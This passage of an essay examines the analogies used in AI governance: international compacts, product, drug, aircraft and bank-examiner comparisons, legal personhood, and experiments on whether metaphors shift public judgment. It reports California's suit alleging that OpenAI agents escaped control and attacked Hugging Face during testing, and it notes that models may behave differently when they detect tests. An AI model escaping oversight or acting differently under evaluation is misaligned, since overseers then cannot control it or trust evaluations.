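British Prime Minister Andy Burnham used the word too. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and its provisions on incidents and outside checks resemble safety rules for nuclear power plants more than a treaty limiting bombs.

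On November 23, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Independent oversight is also the IAEA's purpose, so anyone who designs such a framework will face the same problem of inspecting software.

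The commitments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security are weak. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed alongside France and Canada. Private companies don't sign nuclear treaties, but including them here is sensible given how AI is built. However, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a nuclear agreement without either superpower would have done little to limit the Cold War arms race.

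## Products, drugs and banks: comparisons in domestic law and regulation

A government can make laws for the AI companies on its own territory even if it can't persuade a rival to sign a treaty. Officials and judges usually start by comparing AI to something the law already covers. The comparison they choose largely determines whether the state steps in before a company releases a model, while the company is running it, or after the model has done harm.

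| Comparison | Legal tool | What the tool relies on | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Safety standards, compensation for defects | A finished item with known uses and agreed tests | Only for narrow systems |
| Drug | Approval before sale | A known dose and trials that predict effects | No dose, and tests that predict less |
| Aircraft | Certification of each design | A stable design and decades of accident data | Frequent new versions, few incident reports |
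| Bank | Resident examiners | Audited accounts and power to intervene | Neither, though some evaluators have access |
| Employee | The employer pays for harm | An employer who directs the work | Developer and user share control |
| Legal person | The entity itself pays | Its own assets and people who answer for it | Neither |

### Collage tools and art inspectors

Judges depend on analogy more than legislators do, because they must decide the case in front of them even if no law mentions AI. In LawAI's review, Maas adds that people trust familiar categories and that extending an old rule is easier than writing a new one. Judges can also agree that a new case resembles an old one even when they disagree about a law's purpose.

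Artists who sued over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called them "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they were trained on. Others replied that such a program is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A collage may infringe copyright, but taking measurements probably doesn't.

"Collage" is wrong as a general description. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took up about four gigabytes and learned from roughly two billion images, and two bytes per image is far too little to store a picture. But in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and obtained about 100 near-copies. The comparison to an inspector with a ruler also leaves out the fact that developers copy every picture before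 training. A judge can consider whether those copies were lawful, and whether a particular output is too close to a particular picture, without choosing an analogy for the program.

Another dispute concerns Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for content other people created. According to The Regulatory Review, chatbot makers would probably have this protection if courts treated a chatbot as a search engine, but not if they treated it as a content provider. Under Bartha's test, the search engine comparison fairly clearly fails when a chatbot accuses a real person of a crime it invented, because the protection depends on somebody else having written the text.

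### Products and public nuisances

The European Union's AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law. Companies must show that a high-risk system meets certain requirements before they put it on the market, and the level of risk depends on what the system is for. Classifying risk by purpose works well for a toaster but is harder for a general-purpose model, which may both draft contracts and manage servers, and which its developer may soon replace. Maas warns that product rules can also miss dangers during development and violations of rights that don't look like consumer harms. The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026).

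The attack on Hugging Face was a danger of this kind, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, using experimental models that nobody had bought. When California sued OpenAI in November, its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and didn't allege a defective product. A public nuisance is something that endangers a whole community, such as a factory that poisons a river.

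The attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court accepts this account, it will consider what OpenAI could foresee, without having to settle what goals the agents had or what they resemble.

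Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing out that its neighbors pollute too.

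### Drugs, aircraft and cars

The United States has already tried an informal version of approval before release. In April 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back its Mythos model until officials had "figured everything out", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. In a June essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei cited Mythos's cyber abilities as proof of AI's risks and argued that existing transparency rules were no longer enough. He compared the most advanced models to airplanes. He wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

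An American drug company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the regulator that the drug is safe and effective. Carmakers instead certify their own cars against federal standards and recall them if they turn out to be unsafe. SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic’s “The Briefing”*, an analyst's account of an Anthropic event, says that Amodei and the banker Jamie Dimon opposed a rumored order modeled on drug approval and preferred the approach used for cars. A power to block dangerous models would go further than the rules for cars, but it wouldn't have to involve approving every model.

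Opponents also use comparisons. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their long lines. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both men were arguing about how much regulation burdens industry, which is a separate question from whether testing would catch a dangerous model.

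Drug trials are useful because they predict what will happen to later patients. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular severe reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A developer could do the same calculation after 3,000 test runs of a model, but there are three problems.

- A pill can't tell that it is in a trial, whereas AI models often notice tests and may behave differently in them.
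- A model that handles 100 million tasks a day could cause 100,000 incidents a day at a rate of one in 1,000.
- AI has no dose. The same model may be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when thousands of copies have internet access.

Aviation regulators can learn from decades of crash investigations, but AI regulators have little comparable data, partly because companies choose much of what they disclose. North Carolina's Senate Bill 735 would require developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but Gaikwad and colleagues found that the bill had not advanced since 2025. Years of such reports would strengthen the comparison between AI and aircraft.

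### Bank examiners without a bank examiner's powers

Bank examiners continue to supervise a bank after it opens. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to AI companies, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started to receive such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

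Zhao reports that Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean who studies bank supervision, told CNBC that bank examiners and the evaluators Amodei proposed have fundamentally different jobs. Examiners at a large bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The proposed evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, they look a lot like an internal compliance department. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

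An early test of the arrangement had mixed results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. Bank examiners generally can't do that, because American rules keep their reports confidential. METR has much less power than a bank examiner, but it is freer to warn the public.

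Bank examiners can also measure how large a loss a bank can absorb. If a bank has lent $100, of which $8 is its owners' money, it can lose up to $8 and still repay its depositors, and regulators set a minimum for the owners' share. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a company is to losing control of its AI.

Bank supervision is an imperfect model even for banks. Hill acknowledged that it has failed to prevent major collapses and that its costs may favor large firms. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, recent federal policies have made it harder for examiners to criticize banks, and the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap those policies because of the risks from AI.

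Voluntary access can also turn out to be narrower than a company promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. A law could set a minimum, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring leading developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Developers would still hire their own evaluators, so this would address only part of Hill's objection.

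### Employees and legal persons

People who call AI a digital worker rarely mention that employers have to pay for their workers' mistakes. If a driver hits a parked car while making a delivery, the employer is usually liable, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. The same rule would make a shop responsible for false promises made by its AI sales agent, and nobody would have to prove that the agent meant to deceive.

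The rule is harder to apply when control is split. The shop decides what the agent does, but the developer trained it and may change it overnight. North Carolina's House Bill 934, which is also stuck in committee, would favor developers when a professional such as a doctor uses AI and it makes an error. The professional alone would be responsible to the client. That is reasonable for a lawyer who could have checked a citation, but much less so if one hidden flaw misleads a thousand doctors, because only the developer can fix it for all of them.

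Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think existing categories such as "product", "platform" and "infrastructure" fit advanced AI badly and produce contradictory rules. They compare this to the treatment of digital currencies in the United States, where the same asset can be property for tax purposes and a commodity or a security for market regulators. Having several categories is less of a problem than they suggest. A van is taxable property, a product when its brakes fail and a vehicle when a police officer stops it, and the law doesn't have to choose one category. Categories conflict only when they lead to different answers to the same legal question, as "search engine" and "content provider" do.

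Their alternative is to treat an AI system as an actor in society when others must plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. They argue that corporations gained legal recognition in a similar way, because people were already dealing with them as actors. This test is too broad, because a credit score meets all three conditions for someone who wants a mortgage, even if it comes from a simple formula. The law handles credit scores by regulating the firms that produce and use them.

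The test also gives different results for different people. In one of their examples, software at Britain's welfare department wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud. The software was a tool for the department, which could pause parts of the system, but it was more like an official for the claimants, who had no meaningful way to contest the result. The claimants needed a right to challenge the department, which doesn't require a new kind of actor.

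There is also a good reason not to make AI a legal person. Unlike a corporation, an AI model has no assets to pay damages and no directors who can appear in court, so making it liable would mainly protect the company behind it.

### What officials borrow

Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council in 2026 and studied 49 documents from 19 states. The members they quote looked mainly to other governments for examples. One recalled asking, "Who else has done this?" States readily copied the practice of keeping an inventory of their own AI systems, because existing offices could compile it. A right to challenge a decision is harder to copy because it requires legislation and staff. North Carolina's agencies therefore have to notify people their AI may affect, but those people can't enforce the duty.

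Some members did put AI in a familiar category. One said that talking about AI means having "an energy and a land use discussion", which suggests regulating it through zoning and disclosure of power consumption. Another suggested that a community could accept a datacenter in return for 10% of its tokens free, much as towns bargain with other developers.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one manifesto from each of three camps and argue that broad stories about AI narrow the options governments consider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe and wants strict international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance and sees regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on present injustice and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison shows which policies go with which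 story, but not whether the story led to the policy. An investor, for example, may have opposed regulation long before writing a manifesto.

Anthropic included Amodei's description of powerful AI in its March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The company predicted AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, and used the forecast to argue for tighter chip export controls, government testing and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI. The idea of AI as a replacement for workers has led to a bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI.

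A statute needs a measurable threshold, which "genius" does not provide. California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An article on the legal site Lawfare that compares state and federal bills with Amodei's 2026 essay criticizes many of the bills for treating AI as static, so their definitions may not fit later models. A fixed number of operations has the same weakness, because algorithms keep improving.

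## Experiments on whether AI metaphors change judgments

To find out whether a metaphor changes people's judgments about AI, researchers need to randomly assign people to read different descriptions. Surveys can show which metaphors people use for AI and whether their attitudes differ accordingly, but not whether the metaphors cause the difference. Readers also can't tell from a manifesto or a lawsuit whether its comparison changed anyone's mind or only expressed a view the writer already held.

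### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers discarded answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

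The most common groups were tools (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Libraries made up 5%, and only 57 people called AI a thief. None of the 20 groups corresponds to electricity, a nuclear weapon or a country. The question was about how AI works, which may have discouraged comparisons based on its effects.

Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The metaphors' warmth scores rose by 41%, and their competence scores fell by 8%. Software produced these scores by comparing each answer with lists of words, and some of the results were odd. It scored "Shoddy thief" as warm and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold.

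People's metaphors for AI correlated with their attitudes toward it, but not strongly. Demographics, the date and people's use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether people distrust AI because they see it as a thief, for example, or call it a thief because they already distrust it. Participants also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so having just written "thief" could have lowered a person's rating.

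### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphors and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, with identical statistics. In the earlier experiments, people then suggested solutions, which coders classed as enforcement, such as more police and jails, or social reform, such as better schools. In the last two, people chose which issue to investigate, and choosing the police or prisons counted as enforcement.

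| Experiment | How the word appeared | Answers | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In several vivid phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | Once, in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a synonym task before a report without the metaphor | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | Once, in the first sentence | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | Once, in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

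The metaphor affected people's answers only when it described crime and came early in the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor changes how people interpret what follows, including ambiguous phrases such as "defense systems". Only 3% to 15% of people said the metaphor was important to their answer, and most pointed to the statistics instead.

The Institute for Law & AI says the metaphor didn't change the majority's preference. That is true of the first experiment but not the second. In the second, many people had suggested only hiring more police, so the researchers also asked what the police were for. Once coders took the answers into account, enforcement had 59% support among people who read "beast" and 37% among those who read "virus".

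In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's study, the metaphor shifted support for enforcement by about 18 to 22 percentage points, more than the 8-point difference between Republicans and other participants.

### The failed replication and the reply

In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a list of policies. The metaphor influenced even those who couldn't remember it.

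Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this test in four experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and versions without words such as "ravaging" that might reinforce the metaphor. They found no effect in any of the experiments. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the averages in the largest experiment were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

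In two of the experiments, people also stated their preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime moved them toward enforcement whichever version they saw, and their earlier preference strongly predicted their later one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated it 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform. When they combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 30% of those who read "virus". Under the old classification, "virus" made people more favorable to enforcement than "beast" did.

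The effect reverses when one answer is moved to another category, so it is weak evidence, especially since the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then removed the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61% of those who read "beast" and 53% of those who read "virus". If the metaphor had no effect, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported 4% because they tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor, instead of comparing the two groups.

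In the same experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, so party mattered almost three times as much as the metaphor. In the 2011 result, the metaphor mattered more than party. The metaphor probably has an effect of only a few percentage points. Stone calls well-chosen metaphors "highly persuasive", citing the 2013 study among others, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

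### Names for algorithms and characters for chatbots

Steen and colleagues suggest that their metaphors may have failed to change judgments because people already understood crime. People know less about AI, so a name or metaphor could influence them more.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the term used for software that makes or supports decisions changes how people judge it. In the first of two experiments, 397 people judged a system after reading one of ten terms for it, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". In the second, 622 people read about a system that made decisions at work, such as whom to hire, and only the term varied. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

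These experiments are good evidence that a name alone can change how people judge an AI system. But the participants had little other information, and only about 40 people read each term in the first experiment. Some differences in judgment may also be reasonable, since a robot and a statistical model aren't the same thing.

People's own experience with an AI can reverse the effect of a flattering metaphor. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people planned a trip with a chatbot that was operated by a hidden human. Participants read a description comparing the chatbot to a character, such as a toddler (warm but not competent) or a shrewd executive (competent but cold). The operators didn't know which description each participant had read.

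People found the chatbot easier to use, and were more willing to adopt it, when the metaphor suggested low competence. Metaphors that suggested high competence apparently created expectations that even a human couldn't meet. Yet in a separate experiment, people were more eager to try a chatbot if its metaphor suggested competence. Calling AI a "country of geniuses" could likewise attract customers and then disappoint them, although planning a trip is very different from judging a forecast or a law.

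### Human-like language, warnings and races

The largest test of language that describes AI as human-like found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether humans could lose control and whether AI will replace human workers.

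The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if the wording has an effect with how likely they are if it has none. On 12 of 13 measures, including the overall measure of job replacement, the evidence favored no effect. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers. These results are good evidence against a large immediate effect, but the study could have missed a small one.

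Another 97 people read articles about AI's dangers, which included the claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their expectations about job replacement didn't change, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive. This part had no comparison group, so some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The articles also combined the nuclear comparison with other arguments, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed.

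In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) also varied the message rather than a metaphor. They described AI's environmental effects positively or negatively to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message made people more optimistic, more favorable to subsidies for AI-enabled technology and less supportive of regulation.

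An experiment on the arms race has a similar limitation. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, GovAI researchers told all their American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short articles.

- A national security official urged the United States to stay ahead.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
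- Stephen Hawking appealed to common humanity, alongside the same warning of war.

Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, lowering support for more military investment in AI by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning, so the difference may have come from the speaker or the appeal to humanity. Because the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment can't show whether the word "race" matters.

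Many respondents supported both cooperation with China and military investment. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an American poll from April 2026 in which most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Mentioning the rivalry evidently doesn't make most voters reject regulation, but the poll had no version that left out China for comparison.

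### From survey answers to policy

None of these experiments tests "country of geniuses", "normal technology" or the description of AI as a workforce, and there may be no published test of them. None isolates the effect of describing AI as a threat to jobs either. A useful experiment would give everyone the same facts about what an AI can do and change only the name. It would also include a plain description and ask people their views beforehand, as two of Steen's experiments did. If the effect were about eight percentage points, as in the choice between patrols and education, researchers would need around 600 people per description for an 80% chance of detecting it.

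A shift of a few points could still decide a close vote. Most of the experiments also involved a single reading, while people may hear for years that AI is a race or a new species. Hou and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repetition would add up. They might not, because people who follow the debate also hear rival metaphors and criticism of each.

The participants were mostly students and people recruited online. Officials may respond differently because they have advisers, legal duties and often an established position. The officials in North Carolina looked mainly to what other governments had done. An analogy can also affect legal rulings without persuading the public, because judges decide whether a chatbot counts as a search engine.

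Forecasts can also change with the description of what is being forecast. AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for automating every task and for automating every occupation. But these are different milestones, whereas "beast" and "virus" described the same crime wave.

People may choose a metaphor to suit a view they already hold, or change it after their view changes. In Hou's experiment, people who had read about AI's dangers later used more human-like language to describe a chatbot in their own words. Cheng and colleagues suggest following the same people over time, which could show whether they start calling AI a friend before or after they begin to trust it.
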